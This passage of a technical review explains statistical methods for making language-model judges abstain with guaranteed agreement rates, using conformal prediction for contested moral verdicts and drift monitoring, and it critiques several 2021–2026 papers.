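The deployer starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how many calibration cases the judge accepts (*n*) and how many of those verdicts disagree with people (*k*). The observed rate *k*/*n* could be low by luck, so the method computes an upper bound on the true rate:

$$R^{+} = \max\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of disagreements in *n* cases when each case has probability *R* of being a disagreement. The bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which the probability of seeing no more disagreements than were observed is at least *δ*.

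Suppose the judge accepts 200 calibration cases and disagrees with people on 8 of them, or 4%. With *δ* at 5%, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 7%. If the true rate were higher than that, we would see 8 or fewer disagreements less than 5% of the time. The threshold meets a 10% limit but not a 5% limit, even though the observed rate is below both.

To pass the 5% limit with 200 accepted cases, the judge could disagree with people on at most 4. It could also pass with more data. With 80 disagreements in 2,000 cases, the observed rate is still 4%, but the upper bound is about 4.8%.

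If the threshold passes, the deployer tries a slightly lower one, and continues until one fails. The judge then uses the last threshold that passed. The fixed order matters because a deployer who tested a hundred thresholds and kept the most lenient one that passed would probably choose one that passed by luck. With a fixed order, the method can return a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most *δ*.

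### Simulating annotators to estimate confidence

This procedure is valid even with a poor confidence measure. But a poor measure mixes right and wrong verdicts, so the test fails early and the judge abstains on most cases. Jung and colleagues found that the usual measures were poor. GPT-4's stated confidence in its choices between chatbot replies separated right from wrong choices with an AUROC of 55%, close to guessing. The probability the model assigned to its choice did better, at 64%, but greatly overstated its accuracy.

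Their alternative is to simulate several annotators. Each simulated annotator is a prompt with up to five examples of one person's past choices, followed by the new case, and the model predicts what that person would choose. The confidence is the average probability for the favored text:

$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \text{examples from annotator } j)$$

Suppose five simulated annotators give text A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7. The average is 0.75, so the judge picks A with 75% confidence, whereas a single prompt might have given 95%.

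On the chatbot replies, this raised GPT-4's AUROC to 72% and cut its calibration error from 21.7% to 9.5%. With randomly assigned labels in the examples, the AUROC was still 70.5% and the calibration error 11.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over several different prompts rather than from imitating real people.

### Passing cases from cheap judges to stronger ones

A weak model can be accurate on the cases where it is confident, so not every case needs an expensive one. Jung and colleagues start with Mistral-7B, a small open model. When a model's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to the next model, first GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system abstains.

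The deployer calibrates each model's threshold only on the cases that the earlier models declined. With three models, each test uses *δ*/3, so the chance that at least one threshold is bad is at most *δ*. If all three thresholds are good, the whole system meets the promised rate of agreement, because its error rate is a weighted average of the three models' error rates.

The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, real chatbot conversations from Chatbot Arena, and Auto-J, a benchmark for judges. They set *δ* to 10% and repeated each test 1,000 times, randomly splitting the cases into calibration and test sets each time.

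| Data | Target agreement | GPT-4's agreement without abstaining | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 90% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 78.5% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 63.2% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The method met the promised rate of agreement in slightly more than 90% of runs on all three, as it should. The upper bound was essential. When the researchers instead chose the lowest threshold at which GPT-4's observed rate of disagreement was acceptable, coverage on the summaries was about the same, at 57.7%, but only 47.5% of runs met the target.

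The savings depend on how many annotators the deployer simulates. On Chatbot Arena, with an 80% target and one simulated annotator, the cascade cost 21.5% as much as one GPT-4 call per case and covered 77.6% of cases. A cascade without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much and covered 68.3%. With an 85% target and five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per case. The four extra annotators raised coverage by only 2.3 points.

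These costs also leave out human review. Jung and colleagues introduce their method with the example of judging a million pairs of texts. At the coverage they achieved on summaries, people would still have to judge 443,000 of them. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that an abstention rate doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases. If reviewers are rushed or no better than the judge, abstaining may not improve the final decisions.

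There is some evidence that the system tends to abstain on contested cases. The researchers had three to five people judge each of 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority when the system gave a verdict, compared with 82% when it abstained. The difference is small, and the system apparently abstained on many pairs that people found clear.

### SCOPE: more coverage for a weaker promise

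Language-model judges often favor whichever text comes first. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) therefore ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives text A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first but 35% when it comes second, the average is 65%, and the judge will probably abstain. This takes two calls to the model instead of five, but it requires the model's probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models.

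SCOPE also uses a more lenient test. A threshold passes if the accepted calibration cases satisfy

$$\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} (e_i - \alpha) \le -1, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{k+1}{n} \le \alpha$$

where *e*ᵢ is 1 if the judge disagrees with people on case *i* and 0 if it agrees. With 8 disagreements in 200 cases, the left side of the second version is 9/200, or 4.5%. This threshold passes a 5% limit, which it failed under the stricter test.

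The difference comes from what each method guarantees. Jung and colleagues limit the chance that a deployer ends up with a bad threshold. SCOPE aims to keep the error rate at or below *α* on average over all the calibration sets a deployer might have drawn, so a particular deployer could easily get a rate above *α*.

Even this average guarantee doesn't always hold. The proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, but the calibration cases alone determine the threshold. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time regardless of its confidence, so no threshold can achieve 10%. If it is right on its ten most confident calibration cases, a 28% chance, the threshold that accepts those ten passes, because (0 + 1)/10 is 10%. The judge will then sometimes give verdicts, and 12% of them will be wrong.

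The problem arises because lowering SCOPE's threshold can either raise or lower the sum in its test. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the standard version of this technique can then fail arbitrarily badly. Larger calibration sets reduce the danger. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when a deployer chooses among *m* settings using *n* calibration cases, the possible excess over the target is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, so four times as many cases would roughly halve it.

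The excess did not appear in Badshah and colleagues' main experiments, which used 1,000 calibration cases. With a limit of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three benchmarks. Coverage varied much more, from 25 to 54% on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations, and from 59 to 98% on RewardBench. Stricter limits sharply reduced coverage. With a limit of 5%, the best coverage on MT-Bench was about 7%.

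Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE covered up to three times as many MT-Bench cases as *Trust or Escalate*, but the comparison is unfair to the older method. They replaced its averaged probabilities with a count of votes among five simulated annotators. That count can take only three values, which left very few possible thresholds to test. The older method's guarantee is also stronger, which would lower its coverage even with an equally good confidence measure.

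### Choosing the best of many replies

Developers often need a judge to pick the best of ten replies instead of the better of two. With ten options, the judge's probabilities are spread more thinly, and a high probability is a less reliable sign that the judge is right. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into two steps. The judge first uses conformal prediction, the subject of the next section, to make a shortlist that should have at least a 90% chance of containing the reply people prefer. It then picks the top reply on the shortlist if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up, and abstains otherwise.

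If the second step is right at least 90% of the time when the preferred reply is on the shortlist, the overall guarantee is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha) = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$$

where *α* is the error allowed in the first step and *ε* the error allowed in the second.

This multiplication needs the extra assumption that the shortlist is at least as reliable on the accepted cases as on all cases. Suppose the shortlist misses the preferred reply in 10% of cases, the judge accepts half of all cases, and every miss is among those it accepts. The shortlist then fails on 20% of the accepted cases, and the guaranteed agreement falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The researchers found that the assumption roughly held on their data, but a deployer would have to check it again on new data.

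With ten replies per case, the strongest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with people on 54 to 60% of cases when it had to answer all of them. With the two-step method, it answered 64 to 72% of cases and met the 81% agreement target in at least 95% of runs. A cascade of three judges answered up to 81% of cases on Reddit summaries.

The "human" choice in these tests is partly artificial. In the original data, people compared two replies at a time, and the researchers built sets of ten around the reply that people had preferred most often. When there weren't enough other replies, language models wrote more, modeled on replies that people had rejected. Nobody read all ten and chose the best, so some of the added replies may have been better than the one treated as the human choice.

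The comparison with a one-step method is also hard to trust. The researchers report that *Trust or Escalate*'s guarantee often fails with ten replies because confidence no longer ranks the cases properly. In theory, poor ranking should reduce coverage without invalidating the guarantee, since the test on each threshold remains valid. Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. In one test, the one-step method averaged 86% agreement, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across runs, but reportedly missed the 81% target in 21% of them. With that average and spread, fewer than 10% of runs could have fallen below 81%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

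The table compares what the three methods offer. Their coverage figures come from different data, judges and targets, so they don't show which method is best.

| Method | Task | Promise | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | Better of two | Agreement meets the target, except with probability *δ* | 56% at a 90% target on summaries |
| SCOPE | Better of two | Error stays within the limit on average, though the proof has a gap | 25–98% at a 10% error limit |
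| *Localize-Then-Decide* | Best of 5 to 20 | Agreement meets the target, except with probability *δ*, if the shortlist assumption holds | 64–72% at an 81% target with its strongest judge and ten replies |

### What might change with moral verdicts

All three papers test general preferences, such as which summary or chatbot reply is better. There seems to be no published test of these guarantees on moral verdicts, such as whether the narrator of a story did something wrong. The closest evidence comes from datasets about harmful replies.

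Badshah and colleagues tested two fairly small judges on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons focused on safety. The judges matched people's choices on only 68 to 71% of pairs. To keep errors within 10%, they had to abstain on most pairs, leaving coverage at 14% for one judge and 20% for the other. A company using either as a safety filter would need people to review at least four out of five cases. A stronger judge would probably cover more.

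The HH-RLHF dataset mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness. Li, Zhou and colleagues report 72% coverage on it at their 81% target, but don't separate the two kinds of comparison. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), which trains a separate model to estimate a judge's confidence, also uses HH-RLHF. In its test of accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever GPT-4's own confidence was at least 85%, agreement fell short of 85% in all 1,000 runs. A deployer therefore shouldn't skip the calibration step, even with a capable judge.

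Contested cases would probably reduce coverage further, partly because their labels are less consistent. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels in their calibration set, the error rate stayed within the limit, but coverage for their largest judge on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 2%. A drop is expected, because even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong 10% of the time. The effect could be similar if a deployer of an ethical judge collects one person's verdict per story and that person disagrees with the majority on one story in ten. Collecting several verdicts per story and using the majority would help.

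Models may also be too decisive about moral questions for their confidence to be useful. In the study of kidney patients, Dickerson and colleagues found that models hardly ever expressed indecision where people did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models closely matched people's average preferences, but their preferences were almost deterministic where people's were graded. If a judge is 99% confident about both clear and contested cases, no confidence threshold can separate them. The test would still protect the deployer, but possibly by making the judge abstain on nearly everything.

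A judge can also look for more information before abstaining. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that checks whether answers are correct searches the web when it is unsure, and abstains only if it remains unsure. Searching could occasionally help with a moral verdict, for example by finding out whether a local law required the act being judged, but it cannot settle whether someone should have skipped her sister's wedding.

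### How a guarantee fails when the cases change

The guarantees assume exchangeability. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on replies from one group of chatbots and testing on replies from another. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. But the questions and the people whose preferences the method predicted came from the same website in both cases, so the result is reassuring only about new chatbots.

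Badshah and colleagues tested a larger change and got much worse results. They calibrated SCOPE with a 10% error limit on RewardBench, where their judges are very accurate, and then used it on Chatbot Arena. One judge's error rate rose to 20.3%. Its coverage was 97.7%, close to the 98.2% on RewardBench, so a deployer who tracked only how often the judge abstained would have missed the increase in errors. When they calibrated on Chatbot Arena and tested on RewardBench, the error rate was only 3.8%, but the judge abstained on many cases it would have judged correctly.

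The mix of cases alone can cause such a failure, even if the judge performs just as well as before on each type. Suppose that, among the cases it accepts, an ethical judge is wrong on 2% of everyday acts and 22% of acts by institutions, such as a hospital that turns away patients with unpaid bills. If a share *q* of the accepted cases is about institutions, then

$$\text{selective risk} = (1-q)\times 2\% + q \times 22\%$$

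When 90% of accepted cases are everyday and 10% are institutional, the selective risk is 4%. A calibration set of 200 accepted cases would then typically contain 8 disagreements, about four of each type, and the threshold would pass a 10% limit as before. If the judge is later used in a service where half of the accepted cases are institutional, the selective risk rises to 12%. The promise no longer holds, even though the threshold is the same and the judge is no worse at either type of case. The promise fails whenever more than 40% of accepted cases are institutional.

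The promise also doesn't guarantee accuracy on institutional cases, even when it holds overall. With the original mix, the judge keeps its overall error rate well below 10% but gets more than one in five institutional cases wrong. Its accuracy on quarrels between flatmates doesn't help a patient who complains about a hospital.

Testing each type separately would reveal this. With 4 disagreements in 180 everyday cases, the 95% upper bound is about 5%, which passes a 10% limit. With 4 in 20 institutional cases, the bound is about 40%, which fails. The calibration set has too few institutional cases to support a promise about them. Even with no disagreements, the judge would need at least 29 accepted institutional cases to pass.

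### Adding a separate domain check

The guarantee therefore applies to a particular stream of cases and to the judge as it was at calibration. A deployer who changes the prompt or retrains the model has to calibrate again. Recalibration is especially important for SCOPE because it relies on consistency between the two orders, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. After such training, the old threshold could accept more verdicts and more mistakes.

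A judge can be wrong with high confidence about an unfamiliar kind of case, so a domain check should come before the confidence threshold. The check could be a question on a form about who performed the act, a separate classifier that recognizes institutional cases, or a person who sorts the cases. Only cases that pass would go to the judge, which could still abstain if its confidence was low.

The check doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Take 1,000 cases that the judge would accept, half of them about institutions. Suppose the domain check stops 80% of the institutional cases and wrongly stops 10% of the everyday ones. The judge then gives verdicts on 450 everyday cases, with about 9 mistakes, and 100 institutional ones, with about 22. Its selective risk falls from 12% to 5.6%, back within the limit, but it now gives 550 verdicts instead of 1,000. (Methods that reweight the calibration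 cases to match a new mix are another option, which the next section covers.)

A deployer can also check for unanticipated changes by having people label a random sample of accepted cases. Suppose they label 100 cases each month, and the deployer investigates if the judge is wrong on 8 or more. If the selective risk is still 4%, there is about a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. If it has risen to 12%, there is about a 92% chance that the deployer will notice in the first month. By then the judge will have given a month of verdicts at the higher error rate, so the audit works best as a backup for the domain check.

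## Conformal prediction for contested verdicts and unfamiliar inputs

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible verdicts, whereas a judge that abstains gives either one verdict or none. The set is guaranteed to contain the right verdict at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If a moral classifier returns both "wrong" and "not wrong", the deployer can send the case to a person. A variant tests whether an input resembles the calibration set, which a confidence threshold can't do.

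### From 99 scores to a set of verdicts

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities and needs only a calibration set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this set doesn't have to come from the same source as the training data. A deployer can therefore take a classifier trained on ETHICS and calibrate it on stories from its own users.

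Each calibration case gets a score, which is high when the classifier gave the right label a low probability:

$$s(x,y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$$

If the classifier gives "wrong" a probability of 80%, the score is 0.2 when people call the act wrong and 0.8 when they call it "not wrong".

The deployer then sorts the scores and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cutoff, where *n* is the number of calibration cases and *α* is the error limit. With 99 cases and a limit of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff *q*:

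$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le q\,\}$$

A label needs a probability of at least 30% to enter the set with a cutoff of 0.7, and at least 80% with a cutoff of 0.2. The table shows the results for three accounts under each cutoff, using invented probabilities.

| Account | Probability of "wrong" | Set if the cutoff is 0.7 | Set if the cutoff is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read my flatmate's diary" | 96% | wrong | wrong |
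| "I skipped my sister's wedding because my ex-husband would be there" | 60% | wrong, not wrong | empty |
| "I handed in a lost wallet" | 3% | not wrong | not wrong |

With two labels and one cutoff, a classifier can return sets containing both labels or empty sets, but never a mix of the two. A cutoff above 0.5 always lets at least one label pass, and a cutoff below 0.5 lets at most one pass. The cutoff falls below 0.5 when the classifier is right on at least 90 of the 99 calibration cases. Empty sets therefore appear only because the classifier is more accurate than the 10% error limit requires, and they don't indicate that the input is strange. The deployer can send these cases to a person too, or choose a stricter error limit, at which doubtful cases get both labels.

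The 90% is the sets' coverage, the rate at which they contain the true label, not the accuracy of the single verdicts. Suppose that out of 1,000 inputs, 400 get both labels and 600 get one. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so if coverage is exactly 90%, all 100 misses fall on the 600 single verdicts, and one in six of those is wrong. At the same coverage, a more accurate classifier might produce 70 empty sets, which always count as misses, and 930 single verdicts, of which only 30, or about 3%, would be wrong. A deployer who wants to limit errors among the single verdicts should use the thresholds for abstaining judges.

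### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee follows from exchangeability. If the 99 calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new case's score for its true label is equally likely to land at any of the 100 ranks. The set contains the true label whenever that score is among the 90 lowest, which has a probability of 90%. In general, if there are no ties,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(Y \in C(X)) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

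This argument doesn't require a good classifier. If the classifier's probabilities were random noise, the sets would still contain the true label 90% of the time, but they would be useless.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a deployer might have collected. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage a particular deployer gets has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 86% or 94% would not be surprising. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

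A deployer should also check coverage on fresh labels, because implementations can have errors. In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) applied nine conformal methods to ratings by language-model judges, to produce intervals that would contain the human rating 90% of the time. Some methods reached the target with wide intervals, while others gave narrower intervals that often contained the human rating less than 85% of the time. Liu split the data at random, so exchangeability should have held. The shortfall probably comes from how the software used the calibration cases.

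The 90% is also an average over inputs. If 900 of 1,000 stories are short and 100 are long, coverage of 92% on the short ones and 72% on the long ones gives 90% overall. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee 90% for each input without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

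### Separate cutoffs for separate groups

A deployer can get a guarantee for each group by calibrating the groups separately, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) calls group-balanced conformal prediction. Suppose the cutoff is 0.55 for stories under 50 words, so that a label needs a probability of at least 45% to be included, and 0.85 for longer stories, so that a label needs at least 15%. If the classifier gives "wrong" a probability of 80% and "not wrong" 20%, a short story gets only the label "wrong", while a long story gets both labels.

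This also helps with the earlier example of a judge that receives more and more complaints about hospitals and other institutions. If institutional cases have their own cutoff, the guarantee still holds when their share rises from 10% to 50%, as long as the new institutional cases resemble those in the calibration set.

The deployer must be able to identify a story's group before the verdict. Software can count words, but sorting stories by topic requires a form, a classifier or a person. A long story about a hospital belongs to both a length group and a topic group, and the simplest safe choice is to keep every label that passes either group's cutoff. This can only enlarge the prediction set, so both groups keep their 90% coverage.

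Small groups may have too few calibration cases for a useful cutoff. With an error limit of 10%, a group needs at least nine cases for the cutoff to be finite. With only eight, the cutoff would have to be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so every label stays in the prediction set. Even with nine cases, the group's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across calibration samples.

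Calibrating by verdict can matter as much as calibrating by topic. If 30% of narrators are in the wrong, a judge can reach 90% coverage overall while covering 99% of innocent narrators and only 69% of guilty ones. Nobody knows the true label of a new case, so the method compares each candidate label with a cutoff computed from calibration cases with that label. The coverage guarantee then holds separately for acts people call wrong and acts they don't.

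### What "the true label" means when people disagree

Suppose that 60% of people would call an act wrong and 40% would not. A prediction set that contains only "wrong" includes the majority's label but leaves out the answer of the other 40%. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, distinguish two kinds of coverage. "Voted" coverage is the rate at which sets contain the majority's label. "Aggregated" coverage is the average share of opinion that the sets include, which is 60% in this example.

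Ordinary calibration on majority labels guarantees only the first. To guarantee the second, Stutz and colleagues propose Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which draws several labels at random for each calibration case in proportion to the votes. With ten draws, the case above would enter the calibration set about six times as "wrong" and four times as "not wrong".

Two hypothetical judges always favor the majority's label. People agree completely on 70% of cases and split 60 to 40 on the rest. One judge is 95% confident in every case, like the models that made firm choices between kidney patients. The other is 95% confident on clear cases and 60% confident on contested ones. With a 10% limit and a large calibration set, the judges return the following sets.

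| Judge's confidence on contested cases | Calibrated on majority labels | Calibrated on sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | One label for every case | Both labels for every case |
| 60% | One label for every case | One label for clear cases, both for contested ones |

With majority labels, both judges give a single verdict for every case. Voted coverage is 100%, but aggregated coverage is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 60% = 88%, which is below 90%. With sampled labels, 12% of the draws are minority answers, so the cutoff has to rise until some of them are included. The second judge can do this by returning both labels only on contested cases. The first judge's confidence is the same for both kinds of case, so it has to return both labels for everything. Conformal prediction therefore can't identify contested cases if the judge's probabilities don't distinguish them, but returning both labels for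 every case does make the problem visible.

The shortfall can be much larger with more labels. Stutz and colleagues tested a classifier of skin conditions on 1,949 cases with 419 possible conditions, using dermatologists' rankings of the plausible ones. With calibration on the top-ranked condition and a target of 73% coverage, the sets included only 62% of the dermatologists' weighted opinion. Monte Carlo calibration raised this to 73% and increased the average set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

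Drawing several labels per case weakens the formal guarantee. As *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, the cases are then no longer exchangeable, because each calibration text appears several times and the new text only once. Stutz and colleagues can prove coverage of only 1 − 2*α*, or 80% when *α* is 10%, although average coverage in their experiments was close to 1 − *α*. A deployer who needs a stronger guarantee can draw a single label per case, which restores the full guarantee but makes coverage depend more on which labels happen to be drawn. Another option is to set aside part of the calibration set for a correction, which guarantees almost 90%.

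The votes may also understate how divided people are. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) reports that annotators' habits hid much of the ambiguity in galaxy images, so the resulting sets were too narrow and missed their coverage target. The same could happen if crowdworkers tend to choose "not wrong" when unsure, since an uncertain group would then look unanimous. Asking annotators how confident they are and collecting more votes per case should help.

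Majority labels cause a similar problem earlier, during training. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that these labels force models to express false confidence on ambiguous examples, and argues for training on the full distribution of votes instead. Training a moral classifier this way might produce something closer to the second judge in the table, but it requires vote counts like those in *Scruples*.

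### Predicting the split itself

A set with both labels shows that the judge can't rule out either one, but not whether people split 50 to 50 or 90 to 10. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) applies conformal prediction to the split. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, any of which could be the right one. With two labels, each distribution can be described by a single number, the share of people who would say "wrong", and the simplest credal set is a range of these numbers.

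The model is trained to predict the share of annotators who would call an act wrong, and the score of each calibration case is the distance between the predicted and actual shares. If the 90th smallest of 99 distances is 15 percentage points and the model predicts 60% for a new story, the judge could report that between 45 and 75% of the group would call the act wrong. A range of 45 to 55% would mean that people are almost certainly divided, while a range of 10 to 90% would be too wide to show whether they agree. This score gives every range the same width, except those cut short at 0 or 100%, but Javanmardi and colleagues also describe a score, based on the Dirichlet distribution, that lets the width vary from case to case.

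Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where 100 people had judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other. Average coverage met or exceeded every target. Few moral datasets have so many votes per case. With five annotators, the measured share for a 60/40 case has a typical error of 22 percentage points, and the guarantee applies to this noisy share, not to the real one. Javanmardi and colleagues expect the ranges to contain the real share as well, because noise in the calibration data widens the ranges. Simulations mostly supported this, but proving it requires an assumption about how large the noise can be.

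### The Ghost Annotator

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used conformal-style scores to study how language models differ from the people who label content for moderation. Four small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) rated posts from four datasets on scales of hate speech, unacceptability, offensiveness and violence. For each post and annotator, they computed a score that is high when the model gave the annotator's rating a low probability, especially if it put the remaining probability on a single other rating. A "ghost prediction" is a model rating that no annotator of that post chose.

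The models were generally less certain where annotators disagreed more, which could help deployers find contested cases. However, on ghost predictions, which are verdicts that no annotator agreed with, this relation was strong in some datasets and weak in others. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones on ghost predictions, although they were less confident overall. A confidence threshold would tend to let these verdicts through.

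The rate of ghost predictions is hard to compare across datasets because the number of annotators per post differs. In the offensiveness data, about 32 people rated each post and together used 92% of the available ratings, so a model could hardly pick one that nobody had chosen. The other datasets have five or six annotators per post, which makes picking an unchosen rating much easier.

Lai and colleagues also summarized each model's scores on its ghost predictions as three numbers, which they call the Ghost Annotator, and checked which human annotators had the most similar summaries. If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each demographic group would be among the closest quarter of annotators. With a Ghost Annotator built from the other three datasets, 21 to 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 28 to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were in that quarter.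 These percentages hardly varied between models, and the researchers suggest that the models share a bias from their training text.

This evidence is weak. There were 169 men in the first group and 133 women in the second, so each figure is about one standard error from 25%. The highest and lowest of ten groups would often be that far away by chance. The near-identical results for different models don't add much, because they all compare the same annotators. When the Ghost Annotator came from the offensiveness data itself, the figure for the young African men ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model. Similarity to the Ghost Annotator also may not mean agreement with the model, because the Ghost Annotator summarizes cases in which the model disagreed with everyone.

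The study uses conformal scores but builds no prediction sets and reports no coverage, so it does not have the conformal guarantee. Counting ghost predictions is still a useful check that any deployer with several labels per case can run.

### Does an input resemble the calibration set?

The same ranking argument gives a test for unfamiliar inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with any measure of how unusual an input is, such as an energy or distance score. The calibration cases need no labels, but they should all be ordinary inputs. A new input's p-value is

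$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as extreme}}{n+1}$$

Suppose a complaint about a hospital looks more unusual than all but two of 99 calibration stories. Its p-value is (1 + 2)/100, or 0.03, so a deployer who flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less would flag it.

This rule has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, because an input from the same source as the calibration stories has a 5% chance of being among the five most unusual of the 100. With *n* calibration stories, the p-value can't fall below 1/(*n* + 1), so a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 of them.

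The 5% is again an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the rate for a particular deployer could easily be 3% or 7%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of deployers, such as 90%, but these can miss more of the unusual inputs.

The test's guarantee doesn't cover the unfamiliar inputs it misses, because the calculation uses only ordinary ones. If the score were a random number, the false alarm rate would still be 5%, but the test would also catch only 5% of unfamiliar inputs. Even a good score would probably miss the story of the skipped wedding and the firefighter's sentence. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that an input is within the judge's domain. To estimate how many unfamiliar inputs the test misses, a deployer needs examples of them.

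A 5% false alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false. A deployer who processes inputs in batches can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to a chosen level *α*. For a batch of *m* inputs, the procedure finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *kα*/*m*, and flags the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. But the procedure needs a large calibration set. With 99 calibration cases, no p-value can be below 0.01, so in a batch of 1,000 with a 10% limit, the procedure flags either at least 100 inputs or none.

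### Monitoring a stream for drift

A single p-value of 0.2 means little, but a week of p-values that are mostly below 0.3 suggests the inputs have changed. Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, adds up their logarithms and compares the total with what chance would produce. It assumes the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values from one calibration set aren't. If that set happens to contain few odd stories, every new batch will look slightly odd.

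The effect is tiny for any two inputs but adds up over a large batch. Bates and colleagues show that with *m* new inputs, *n* calibration cases and a nominal rate of 5%, the real false alarm rate is approximately

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1 + m/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the rate is 20.5%. If the calibration set is ten times as large as the batch, it is only 5.8%. A deployer can use small batches or raise the bar for an alarm to compensate.

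A deployer who tests every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Tests for continuous streams avoid this problem by treating the p-values as bets. The deployer compares each input with all earlier ones, so that the p-values are independent, and starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each input, the deployer multiplies the stake by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and higher ones shrink it. The deployer raises an alarm if the stake reaches 100. If the stream has not changed, the multiplier averages no more than 1, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would take the stake from 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm.

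The stake shrinks during long quiet periods, which delays later alarms. The deployer can restart it periodically, but each restart adds a 1% chance of a false alarm. The comparison group also grows to include recent inputs, so slow drift can come to look normal.

These tests detect changes in the inputs, not in how people judge them. If public opinion about an act shifts while people keep describing it in the same words, the p-values will not reflect the shift. Detecting it requires new labels. A deployer who receives these steadily can use online conformal methods, which Hullman and colleagues describe as adjusting the cutoff in response to recent misses.

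### Reweighting for a known shift

When a deployer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, it can reweight the old calibration cases instead of collecting new ones. Each case gets a weight equal to how common such inputs are in the new stream divided by how common they were in the calibration set:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

The cutoff is then the smallest value *t* for which

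$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \le t]}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})} \ge 1-\alpha$$

If all the weights are equal, this gives the ordinary cutoff. *ConfHit* (2026), a method for checking computer-generated designs, uses weights in p-values in a similar way.

Suppose 180 of 200 calibration cases are about everyday acts and 20 are about institutions, but the new stream is split evenly between the two. Everyday cases get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and institutional ones get 0.5/0.1, or 5, so each institutional case counts nine times as much as an everyday one. The uneven weights make the cutoff less precise, roughly as if the deployer had only 72 cases. Separate cutoffs for the two groups would be better here, because they don't require knowing the new mix and they give each group its own guarantee. Reweighting is more useful when the change is gradual or doesn't follow clear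 groups.

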